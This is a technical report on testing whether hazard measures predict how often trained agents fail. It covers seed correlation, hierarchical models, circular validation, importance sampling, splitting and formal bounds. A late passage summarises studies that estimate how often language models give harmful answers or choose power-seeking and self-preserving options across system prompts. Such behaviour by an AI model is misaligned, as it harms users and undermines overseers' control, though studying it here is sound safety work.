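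At an average failure rate of 10%, even a correlation of 0.02 means that the policies' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. Running more episodes per seed would hardly help, because 20 seeds with this correlation can never provide more information than 1,000 independent episodes. Spreading the same 10,000 episodes over 100 seeds would provide as much information as about 3,400 independent episodes.

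The correlation can be much larger. If half the seeds produce agents that walk on the edge and fail 18.3% of the time, and half produce agents that walk one row further in and fail 1.6% of the time, the correlation is 0.078, and the 10,000 episodes give about as much information as 250 independent ones. If 5% of seeds produce agents that always jump off and the rest produce agents that fail 1% of the time, the correlation is 0.83, and the 10,000 episodes give about as much information as 24 independent ones.

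Evaluators have to estimate the correlation from their own policies because published results vary widely. Clary and colleagues trained ten agents per algorithm on each of five Atari games and ran each agent 100 times. In one case the ten agents had almost the same distribution of scores, so apparent differences between small samples came mostly from variation between runs of the same agent. In Space Invaders, the pooled scores had two peaks. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) retrained 28 robot agents with new seeds, and about 90% of the scores changed by less than 2%. *DAGent* (2026) reports standard deviations below 1.6 percentage points across three seeds for its trained language-model agents.

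Such small spreads matter more when failures are rare. Suppose policies' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If the average rate is 50%, the correlation is about 0.001, and 500 episodes per seed give a design effect of 1.5. If the average rate is 2%, the same spread gives a correlation of 0.013 and a design effect of 7.5.

An experiment with only a few seeds can also miss a rare bad policy. When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on PuddleWorld, about 5% of runs performed very badly, so a sample of ten runs would include none of them about 60% of the time. They found that 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately there, but an evaluator would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such policy.

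Results can also cluster by environment. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses eight prediction tasks with 50 seeds each. Results from the same task had a correlation of 0.675, so the 400 results were equivalent to fewer than 12 independent ones. Running more seeds on the same edge therefore can't make up for testing too few edges.

Ignoring the clusters can make noise look like a finding. As a warning, *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) includes a comparison that it labels as not evidence. The comparison treats 90 pairs of results as independent, although some are two readings of the same trained run. This overstates the sample size about tenfold and makes a tiny difference in accuracy statistically significant.

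The simplest safe analysis treats each policy as one data point, with a predicted rate, an observed rate and the difference between them. The clustered standard errors described earlier are less reliable here because they tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and says that with 11 to 20, a nominal 5% test gives a false alarm 8% to 12% of the time. The robot study's 0.983 correlation comes from 540 runs but only six policies, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.998. The association is still strong, but six policies are too few to show how well the model would predict the failure rate of an unusual one.

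### Modelling the differences between policies

One row per policy works well if every policy has plenty of episodes. If some have few, a hierarchical model makes better use of the data by separating chance within a policy from differences between policies. The simplest version is the beta-binomial model. It draws each policy's failure rate θ from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, then draws the number of failures in m episodes from a binomial distribution with probability θ. The average failure rate is μ = α/(α + β), the within-seed correlation is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1), and the variance of the count is

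mμ(1 − μ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The last factor is the design effect. With an average failure rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.02, α is 4.9 and β is 44.1. A policy run 500 times fails 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of 22, compared with 6.7 if every policy had the same failure rate.

The model also improves estimates for policies with little data. If a policy fails in 6 of 20 episodes, its observed rate is 30%, but the model's estimate is (6 + 4.9)/(20 + 49), or 15.8%, because bad luck is a more plausible explanation than a true failure rate that high. If it fails in 150 of 500 episodes, the estimate is 28.2%. This adjustment can make a dangerous policy with few episodes look ordinary, so the report should also include the raw counts.

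A single Beta distribution can't describe agents that split into an edge group and an inner group. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits mixtures of up to four Beta distributions to repeated runs of language models, with test questions in the place of policies. It uses five attempts per question to estimate results over 60 attempts, such as the chance that all 60 succeed. Plugging in each question's observed success rate gave average errors of 13 to 15 percentage points on three collections of questions, and the fitted model reduced these to between 1.4 and 6.6. But no model can fully make up for a small number of questions or policies. For a mathematics test with only 30 questions, the paper's 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

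To test a hazard measure, the evaluator can put its predictions into the model:

logit(θⱼ) = a + b · logit(hⱼ) + uⱼ.

hⱼ is the prediction for policy j, a and b are the calibration intercept and slope, and uⱼ is that policy's remaining error, modeled as normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a related model for language-model tests, where responses are grouped by prompt and prompts are part of larger groups.

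Someone with a new policy most needs to know the value of τ. Suppose a is 0, b is 1 and τ is 0.5. The measure is correct for the typical policy, but among policies with a predicted failure rate of 10%, the middle 95% have true rates from 4% to 23%. If τ is 0 instead, every policy fails at its predicted rate, and the design effect on the prediction errors disappears even if the policies differ greatly in risk. The evaluator can't assume that τ is 0, because that is the claim under test.

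### Manipulation tests

A measure can match a set of policies by coincidence, for example because its push probability is too low and its assumed route too dangerous. It is harder to match by coincidence if the evaluator changes one cause of failure at a time and checks that the predictions and failures move together. On the running example, the push probability and the distance to the drop give these ten-step failure rates:

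| Push probability | On the edge | One row further in |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 1.6% |
| 4% | 33.5% | 5.8% |

Raising the push probability from 2% to 4% multiplies the failure rate by 1.8 on the edge and by 3.6 one row in, where a fall takes two pushes. A measure that doubled its hazard when the push probability doubled would correctly predict an increase in both cases but get its size wrong, especially one row in.

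The table assumes that the agent keeps its route, but a retrained agent may switch to a safer one and fall less often in stronger wind. With the rewards in the earlier example, the inner row becomes a better route than the edge once the push probability exceeds about 2.3%. An agent that trains at 4% and finds the better route has a failure rate of 5.8%, compared with 18.3% for an agent trained at 2%.

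The evaluator should therefore run the test with the policy fixed, to see whether the measure responds correctly to the environment, and again with retraining, to see whether it also follows what the agent learns. The textbook chapter *Policy Validation* includes a fixed-policy version for a system that tells an aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The policy was optimal for a vertical acceleration limit of 1 metre per second squared. When the true limit was 0.25, the computed collision risk rose sharply for some starting positions because the aircraft took longer to respond. With a limit of 1.25, the risk was slightly lower.

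Third, the experiment should vary training length while holding the environment fixed. Christensen and colleagues saw falls on Frozen Lake drop steeply as training went on, and a measure that depended only on the slipperiness of the ice would have missed this. An evaluator can save copies of the policy at several stages of training and compute a hazard for each, but copies from the same run are related, so they don't count as separate seeds.

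Changing something that should make no difference, such as the colour of the ground, also helps. If the predicted hazard changes but the failure rate doesn't, the measure depends on an irrelevant feature, whereas if both change, the policy depends on that feature.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) applies a manipulation test to world models for robots. It selects pairs of nearby conditions between which a policy's success rate drops, then checks whether the world model reproduces the direction and size of the drop. If an evaluator selects pairs by their observed drops, chance will have exaggerated some of those drops, so the evaluator needs new episodes to measure their true size.

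Using the same random numbers in both conditions makes these comparisons more precise. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows that this works if outcomes under the same seed are positively correlated, but can reduce precision if the correlation is negative. On the edge, a simulator can draw one number per step and push the agent if the number is below the push probability. Every walk that ends in a fall at a push probability of 2% then also does so at 4%. The difference between the two failure rates is 15.2 points, and estimating it to a given precision takes about a third as many paired walks as independent ones.

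### Circular validation

All these tests can succeed merely because the simulator uses the hazard measure to decide when the agent fails. *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams* (Huang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) builds such a measure into a simulation of drones near a chemical leak or a wildfire. A hazard field assigns each state s a risk intensity Z(s) between 0 and 1, and an increasing function F converts this into a probability of catastrophic failure. At each step, the simulator triggers a failure with probability F(Z(s)).

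This is a reasonable way to build a training environment, and Huang and colleagues use it to study learning from scarce experience, not to validate the field. But suppose an evaluator computed a hazard from F(Z(s)) and compared it with failures in the same simulator. A drone that visits states s₁ to sₗ fails along that path with probability 1 − Π(1 − F(Z(sₜ))), so the observed failure rate has to approach this value whether or not real drones fail that often.

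Agreement between the predicted and simulated failure rates is little evidence that the measure is accurate on the real edge, because both rates depend on the chance of a fall that the programmer sets. If that chance is 2% per step, the measure predicts 18.3% and about 18.3% of simulated walks end in a fall. At 5%, both rates are about 40.1%. On the real edge, the chance is 3% per step and the failure rate is 26.3%, but you could not learn either figure from these experiments.

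The comparison can still reveal programming errors. It can also test whether the evaluator predicted the agent's route correctly, because the hazard field doesn't determine where a trained policy goes. It doesn't test the per-step hazards.

Partial circularity is easier to miss. An evaluator may estimate the measure's push probability and the simulator's from the same log, so that both share its sampling error. Or the evaluator may count every episode in which a safety filter stopped the agent as a failure, even though the filter acts on the measure under test. The evaluator can check for dependence by doubling the hazard in the measure and rerunning the experiment with the policy unchanged. If the observed failure rate changes, the failures depend on the measure. This check won't detect a shared log, so the evaluator also has to trace where the simulator's numbers came from. The best protection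 is to count failures that arise independently of the measure, either in real walks or in a simulator whose physics somebody else built and measured.

### Finding the cause of a wrong prediction

When the predicted hazard doesn't match the observed failure rate in a fair test, the size of the gap doesn't reveal its cause. The evaluator can look for the cause by replacing the assumed transition model, policy, start states and state description with the true ones, one at a time, and recomputing the hazard each time. The true versions are usually available in a simulator. Elsewhere, the evaluator can estimate them from the test log.

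Suppose the measure predicts 18.3% for a new agent, but only 17 of 1,000 walks end in a fall. The log shows pushes on 2.1% of steps, which would raise the prediction to 19.1%. All the walks started at the far end, as assumed, but the agent walked one row further in than assumed. Using the actual route lowers the prediction to 1.6%, close to the observed 1.7%. The error came from the assumed policy, so a longer log of pushes would not have explained it.

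Errors are harder to separate when several occur at once. Suppose another agent falls in 516 of 2,000 walks (25.8%), while the predicted rate is again 18.3%. The true push probability is 3%, the agent steps off the edge by itself on 1% of steps, and half the walks start midway, with five steps left.

| Ingredients replaced with the true ones | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.3% |
| Push probability | 26.3% |
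| Policy | 26.1% |
| Start states | 14.0% |
| Push probability and policy | 33.3% |
| Push probability and start states | 20.2% |
| Policy and start states | 20.1% |
| All three | 25.8% |

Correcting either the push probability or the policy alone appears to close the gap. An evaluator who stopped after either correction would have a prediction within one standard error of the count but the wrong explanation for the gap. Correcting the start states is also right, but it makes the prediction worse because that error had partly offset the other two. The separate changes add up to 11.4 percentage points, while the gap is 7.5, so it makes little sense to assign each error a fixed share of the gap.

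It helps to check each ingredient against its own data, so that a count of pushes supports the 3% push probability independently of the falls. It also helps to start from the fully corrected calculation and restore the original assumptions one at a time. Restoring the old push probability gives 20.1%, the old policy 20.2% and the old start states 33.3%, so all three corrections matter. The start states are the easiest to test because, as *Policy Validation* explains, the overall failure rate is a weighted average of the hazards from each start, and changing the mix of starts changes only the weights.

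Predicted and observed totals may nearly match even when the state description is incomplete. In the earlier mixture of calm and gusty walks, a measure that doesn't include the wind predicts 183 falls in 1,000 walks, and about 168 occur, all in the gusty half. Adding the wind to the state allows different predictions for walks that differ only in wind, which changing the average push probability, the route or the start states can't do. To find such a missing variable, the evaluator can check whether the prediction errors vary with anything in the log that the measure doesn't use, such as the time of day.

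If a gap remains after all four replacements, the likely cause is the calculation itself or a mismatch in definitions, such as a discount factor in the hazard or timeouts counted as failures. A safety critic is harder to test piece by piece because one network combines all the components. The evaluator can still retrain it on episodes from the current policy, or on episodes with the right mix of start states, to see which change improves its predictions.

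A repaired measure matches the failures that guided the repair, just as a rescaled index matches the failures used to rescale it. The repaired measure therefore needs to be frozen again and tested on a new set of policies.

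## What can be done when failures are too rare to count?

Testing a hazard measure on new policies works only if some of the episodes fail. Suppose n independent episodes all succeed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%. For large n it is very close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. (The upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is higher, about 3.7/n, because that interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.)

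After 3,000 episodes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, so the evaluator can't tell a measure that predicts 0.01% from one that predicts 0.05%. All 3,000 episodes would succeed 74% of the time if the true rate were 0.01% and 22% of the time if it were 0.05%, so the result is only about three times as likely under the lower rate. Separating the two takes about 12,600 episodes. The evaluator then rejects 0.05% if two or fewer episodes fail, which happens 5% of the time when the true rate is 0.05% and 87% of the time when it is 0.01%.

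*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 300 million miles without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the car is worth deploying. Those miles must all come from one policy, so if the company retrains the car halfway through, the count, strictly speaking, restarts from zero.

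### Importance sampling

An evaluator with a simulator can make failures more common and then correct the estimate for that change. For example, an agent that walks three rows further in from the edge falls only after four pushes. With a 2% chance of a push at each of ten steps, it falls in 0.00305% of walks, or about one in 33,000. Counting failures directly would require about 820,000 walks to estimate this rate with a relative standard error of 20%.

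Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, give the correction for a system that acts step by step. Let d(xₜ | sₜ) be the normal probability of the disturbance xₜ in state sₜ, and q(xₜ | sₜ) its probability in the altered simulator. Each run gets a weight w, and the estimate is the weighted share of failures:

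- w = Πₜ d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ);
- p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise.

The policy's own probabilities cancel, so the evaluator only needs to know how likely the disturbances are.

Suppose the simulator raises the push probability to 40% and draws all ten steps' pushes in advance. A walk with k pushes has the weight (0.02/0.40)ᵏ × (0.98/0.60)¹⁰⁻ᵏ. Of 1,000 such walks, about 618 end in a fall. About 251 of these have four pushes and a weight of 0.000119 each, about 201 have five pushes and a weight of 0.0000036 each, and the other falls have weights near zero. The weights of the falls add up to 0.0305, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated fall rate of 0.00305%. Only about 70 walks are needed to reach a relative standard error of 20%.

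These savings depend on the 2% being right. If the real push probability is 3%, the agent falls in 0.0147% of walks, nearly five times as often. More weighted walks would only make the wrong estimate more precise. If the hazard measure uses the same 2%, its agreement with the estimate is circular in the way described earlier.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting leaves the disturbances alone and breaks a rare failure into stages that are each common enough to count. If every run has to pass through the levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K in order before it fails, then

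P(failure) = P(L₁) · P(L₂ | L₁) · … · P(L_K | L_K₋₁),

where L_K is the failure itself. For the agent three rows further in, the levels are the first, second, third and fourth push. The evaluator runs 1,000 walks, of which about 183 get at least one push, and saves the agent's position and step number at that moment. The evaluator then starts 1,000 new walks from saved points chosen at random, and about 88 of them get a second push. The next two stages succeed about 5.3% and 3.5% of the time, and the product of the four shares is again 0.00305%. Ignoring the correlation between walks copied from the same ancestor, these 4,000 walks give a relative standard error of about 24%. Plain counting with 4,000 walks would see no falls at all 89% of the time.

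Most problems have no natural levels, so the evaluator needs a score for how close each state is to failure. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which applies the method to pricing financial derivatives, sets the levels during the run by concentrating on the paths that have made the most progress. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) uses a function that gives higher values to states from which the rare event is more likely. This function is a hazard measure, but it only needs to rank states correctly.

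The ranking must account for time. An agent on the edge has a 16.6% chance of falling with nine steps left but a 2% chance with one step left, and a ranking based on position alone treats the two cases as equal. Earlier methods for deriving the ranking automatically were ineffective for events that are rare because of their timing. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) adds that the efficiency of importance splitting depends strongly on where the levels are.

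### Failures the sampler never meets

Suppose the ground under the agent also gives way in 0.01% of walks, whatever the wind does, so the true failure rate is now 0.013%. If each experiment consists of 1,000 walks with the push probability raised to 40%, the ground never gives way in about nine experiments out of ten. The evaluator then reports a failure rate of 0.003%, less than a quarter of the true rate, with a relative standard error of about 5%. The method is still unbiased, because the altered simulator can produce every kind of failure, but its estimates are far too low in most experiments and far too high in a few. An evaluator who gets one of the low estimates cannot tell from the standard error that it is wrong.

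Methods that adapt the sampler as they go can make this worse, because they shift sampling toward failures already found. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests this on a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions. A sampler that rarely drew extreme values missed the third region and gave clearly biased estimates, while one with heavier tails did much better. Delecki and colleagues note that search methods designed only to find a failure also tend to settle on a single one, such as the most likely or most severe.

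Splitting has the same weakness if the score rises along only one route to failure. If the levels are based on pushes, a walk that was never pushed looks safe even when the ground is about to collapse, and the procedure drops it after the first stage.

### A failure predictor trained on earlier agents

Uesato and colleagues wanted to use a learned hazard measure to choose test episodes, but a good agent fails too rarely to supply the training data. They therefore used data from earlier versions of the agent, which had failed often during training. Their network predicts the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions and the agent's stage of training. This method, which they call a continuation approach, assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures.

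The evaluator samples each starting condition in proportion to its frequency times the square root of its predicted hazard. A start with a predicted hazard of 1% therefore gets ten times as many tests as an equally common one at 0.01%, although its hazard is a hundred times higher. The square root gives the estimate the lowest variance when the predictions are right and the evaluator controls only the start of the episode. Importance weights then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

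They tried this on a simulated racing car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and on a simulated humanoid, where it meant falling over. For the median of five cars, finding one failure took 5 episodes, compared with about 1,000 under random testing. For the median humanoid, it took 33, compared with 110,000. Training that humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes, and 300,000 random test episodes would still have had a 6.5% chance of revealing no failure.

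They also checked the estimated failure rates against counts from 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. The guided method needed 750 driving episodes to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. On the humanoid, the guided method needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. Another test compared 50 humanoid policies saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36, while the guided method picked a policy over three times as reliable.

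This is good evidence that the predictor ranked starts well, at least for agents closely related to those whose data trained it. As with the Hazard Indicator, it is almost no evidence of calibration, because halving every predicted hazard would leave the results unchanged. Uesato and colleagues point this out, and expect their predictor to overestimate hazard because its training data come from weaker agents.

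### Choosing the tests with the measure under test

Using a hazard measure to select episodes is riskier when that measure is what is being validated. Suppose 5% of walks take place in high wind and 1% in fog. The measure correctly gives a 1% hazard in high wind and 0.0001% in clear, calm air. But it also gives 0.0001% in fog, where the agent can't see the edge and actually falls 5% of the time. The true failure rate across all walks is 0.10%, but the measure predicts 0.05%.

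If the evaluator samples 5,000 walks by the square-root rule, about 4,200 are in high wind, and 42 of those end in a fall. Only about eight are in fog. There is about a two-in-three chance that none of those eight ends in a fall, in which case the weighted estimate comes out near 0.05% and appears to confirm the measure. In 5,000 walks chosen at random, about 50 would be in fog, with a 92% chance of at least one fall there. Random sampling gives a much noisier estimate of the total here, but it is far more likely to reveal the mistake.

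Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that underrates the risk of some starts will often make the estimated failure rate too low. Their humanoid predictor raises its estimate for starts unlike any in its training data, which helps if fog is missing from the data but not if the data are misleading. They also suggest running plain random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing. In the example, choosing half of the 5,000 walks at random raises the chance of seeing at least one fall in fog from 34% to 77%.

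The evaluator should report separately how many tests took place where the hazard measure was low, and how many of those failed. The 3/n bound applies to those tests too. Eight walks in fog without a failure give an upper bound of about 31% on the failure rate, which does not support a hazard estimate of 0.0001%.

### Later methods

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard levels of splitting with gradual ones. The method needs a continuous safety score, such as a rocket's distance from the centre of its landing pad. It draws samples from a series of distributions that give more and more weight to dangerous cases, using the slope of the score to find them. A neural network reshapes neighbouring distributions so that they overlap more, which makes the ratios between them easier to estimate.

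All methods had the same budget of simulator calls in each test. Taking the square root of the published mean-square errors gives these typical errors, as a share of the true failure rate:

| System | True failure rate | Plain counting | Splitting | Bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0.0016% | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 0.0023% | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 0.024% | 29% | 12% | 9% |
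| Racing agent A | about 0.0025% | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent B | about 0.00095% | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The figures for the racing agents include only the spread between repeated estimates, because two million runs were too few to determine the true rates precisely. On Mountain Car, splitting did worse than plain counting because its random moves explored the very irregular failure region poorly. A formal proof had guaranteed that the Mountain Car controller would perform well if the car started at rest, but failures appeared when Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed. Their own estimates likewise depend on the distribution of conditions, which they assume is known.

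Delecki and colleagues developed their method because earlier samplers could handle only a few starting parameters or short episodes. The method trains a network to choose each step's disturbance based on the current state, so the sampler can push the system further in whatever direction it is already failing. On four simulated systems, it gave more accurate estimates than plain counting and earlier importance samplers.

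In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply similar methods to language models to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. They shift the model's internal activations to make a less safe version, sample answers from that version, and weight them by how likely the original model was to produce them. They also blend some of the original model's probabilities into the less safe version's, so that any answer the original could give can still be sampled. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The weighted estimates matched these brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The counts can confirm probabilities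 down to about one in 10,000, but not the smaller ones for which the method would be most useful.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods on much rarer events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, in models of one to four layers. For the rarest events, importance sampling over input text often found no triggering input and estimated the probability as exactly zero. Splitting on the model's internal activations mostly avoided this and had the lowest bias. Another method, which tends to overestimate, scored better when underestimates were penalized heavily. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, which produce only about four events at a probability of 10⁻⁹, so a reference value that small has a relative standard error of nearly 50%.

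Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a form of splitting that needs only a model's answers, and applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among others. They estimated the chance of extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries. But the prompts are strings of words generated from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates vary substantially with the model that supplies it. The results can compare models on a common set of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say that they do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. (They add that simulated deployment, which uses more realistic prompts, loses resolution when the behaviour is rare.)

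### Forecasting the tail from a small evaluation

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses queries that haven't yet caused a failure to predict the worst query in a much larger set. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. In this report's terms, each query is a start state and its elicitation probability is its hazard.

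The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail then follows a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend the line. The highest score among n queries should be near the score that a fraction 1/n of queries exceed, so they set the left side to −ln n and solve for ψ. This makes −ln p a power law in n. Suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% above 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude has fallen from 6 to 4, and it should fall by the same factor of 1.5 each time n grows tenfold. The forecast elicitation probability is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries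 and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, although no query in the evaluation had a probability close to either.

To test this, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured the probability that each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions) would produce a specific harmful text. They split the queries into evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and separate simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the evaluation queries instead of only the top ten.

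The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the baseline 72% of the time, so the new method erred on the side of caution more often. Across these worst-query tests, 72% of its forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were that close.

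The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, although 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer relying on a single forecast could not tell whether it was one of these. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the line to only ten points makes each forecast sensitive to the particular queries drawn.

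They forecast two other quantities. The first was the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold that none of the evaluation queries exceeded. For the probability of a revealing keyword, the average log error was about 0.8, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline. The second was the aggregate risk, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), which is the chance of at least one failure if each of n queries gets one answer. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the error was 1.3, compared with 2.5. The aggregate risk is the forecast quantity most like an observed count of failures, and it can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous.

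In most of these tests, the "true" value is a probability read from the model, not a count of harmful answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked them for a keyword. The average log error was only 0.17, and the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would exceed 50% about 75% of the time. In another test, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with power-seeking or self-preserving answers and varied its system prompt. The average log error was 0.06 for forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer under any system prompt, but 1.05 for forecasts of the share of system prompts that would make the model choose one.

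All the simulated deployments drew queries from the same distribution as the evaluation sets, so the experiments test whether the method extrapolates to more queries, but not to a different distribution of queries. Real users may change their requests after a refusal, and Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The forum post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* suggests that the scaling may largely reflect differences between prompts in a dataset. If so, we could learn little from it about how a model's answers vary in one scenario.

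### Near misses

When failures are too rare to count, it is tempting to count near misses and treat them as a substitute. Suppose the evaluator records a near miss whenever the agent that starts three rows further in reaches the edge, whether or not it then falls. In 100,000 walks there are about 86 near misses and 3 falls, so the near-miss rate is much easier to measure. Its relation to the failure rate is

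P(failure) = P(near miss) · P(failure | near miss) + P(failure without a near miss).

Near misses predict failures only if the other two terms are known. For this agent, 3.5% of near misses end in a fall. If the push probability doubles to 4%, near misses become 7.2 times as common, but falls become 14.5 times as common, because 7.1% of near misses now end in a fall. An evaluator who kept using 3.5% would predict half the true failure rate. A policy trained to retreat from the edge could have as many near misses and hardly any falls. If the ground gives way, the agent falls without a near miss.

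Ordinary performance can be an even more misleading guide to how often a policy fails. Sinha and colleagues tested two racing agents with average rewards of 903 and 899, and the one that averaged 903 failed about two and a half times as often as the other.

In a simulator, the evaluator can test the link by restarting the agent from recorded near misses, as splitting does. A thousand restarts from the edge would produce about 35 falls, enough to estimate the 3.5% reasonably well. The evaluator has to repeat this for each new policy, since training may have changed what the agent does near the edge. Outside a simulator, the evaluator can fit the relation on weaker policies that fail often enough to count, then check it on others before applying it to a safer one. The evaluator still has to use randomly chosen episodes to estimate the rate of failures without a near miss. If n episodes contain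 no such failures, the rate could still be up to about 3/n.

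## What have checks in simulated control tasks found?

Simulated control tasks are convenient for testing a hazard measure because researchers can run many episodes and failures harm nobody. But researchers have more often compared one calculated probability with another, or a simulator's success rates with a real robot's, than a predicted failure probability with a count of failures. Most of the results therefore support a ranking or a safe upper bound, and few provide direct evidence about calibration.

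### Upper bounds for trained policies

Bacci and Parker's 2020 method follows whole regions of states at once. It starts from a box, such as a range of pole angles and speeds. The trained network may choose different actions in different parts of the box, so the algorithm computes limits on the network's output over the whole box. If the limits show that the network always or never picks a given action there, the box doesn't need to be split. Otherwise, the algorithm splits it in half and checks each half.

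It then applies the physics to each piece and draws a new box large enough to hold every state the piece could lead to. Each possible fault adds a branch with its own probability. A box that touches the failure region counts as a failure, and when a box contains several pieces, the recursion uses the most dangerous one. The result can't be lower than the true failure probability from any starting state in the original box, but it can be much higher.

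In the tests on the pendulum and the pole on a cart, any action had a 20% chance of executing twice. The horizon was seven steps, while training episodes had lasted up to 1,000. Fifty rounds of refinement split the boxes with high bounds. This raised the number of abstract states for the pendulum from about 160,000 to 225,000 and revealed more starting positions with a bound of zero.

With the randomised policies in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the bound can be loose for another reason. Each action has a range of probabilities within a region, and the calculation may use the worst value in that range at every step. Suppose an agent's own random choice of action sometimes takes it off the edge. The chance is 2% per step wherever it actually walks, but varies from 1% to 5% across the region. The ten-step bound is then 40.1%, although the true figure is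 18.3%. If the algorithm splits the region and the range in the agent's part is 1% to 3%, the bound drops to 26.3%.

The paper's cruise-control example shows how much such choices matter. A trained policy drives a car behind another one and fails if the two collide within seven steps. Bacci and Parker computed twelve bounds, varying the shape of the regions, the widest range of action probabilities allowed in a region, and whether the algorithm merged a new region into an older one that contained it.

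| Shape of regions | Widest range allowed | Bound with merging | Bound without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.33 | 0.084 | 0.040 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | 0.078 | 0.031 |
| Custom polyhedra | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.038 |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Custom polyhedra | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.16 |

All twelve are upper bounds on the same worst-case probability, so the true value is at most 0.031 and the loosest bound is at least 20 times too high. The loosest bound took 29 minutes to compute, and the tightest took 152 minutes. In another example, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. One calculation with rectangles gave a bound of 0.63, but a calculation with octagons proved that the policy never fails from the same starting states. For an inverted pendulum over six steps, both calculations gave a bound of 0.057, and nobody can tell how much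 of that is real risk without a tighter result.

Neither paper compares its bounds with failures counted in simulation, though doing so would be useful and take little effort. The failure rate from any one start can't exceed the worst-case rate, so counting failures from the most dangerous start anyone can find would estimate a lower bound on the worst case. If 1,000 cruise-control runs from such a start produced 25 crashes, a rate of 0.025, the upper bound of 0.031 would be nearly tight.

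A count could also catch mistakes in the calculation. The 2022 paper's printed formula for the highest probability of an action appears to contain one. It should combine the action's own highest network output with the lowest outputs of the other actions, but it uses one minus those lowest outputs. If two actions have outputs of exactly 2 and −3, the policy picks the first 99.3% of the time, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of 11.9%. The software may well use the correct formula, but a proof about the intended method can't establish whether it does.

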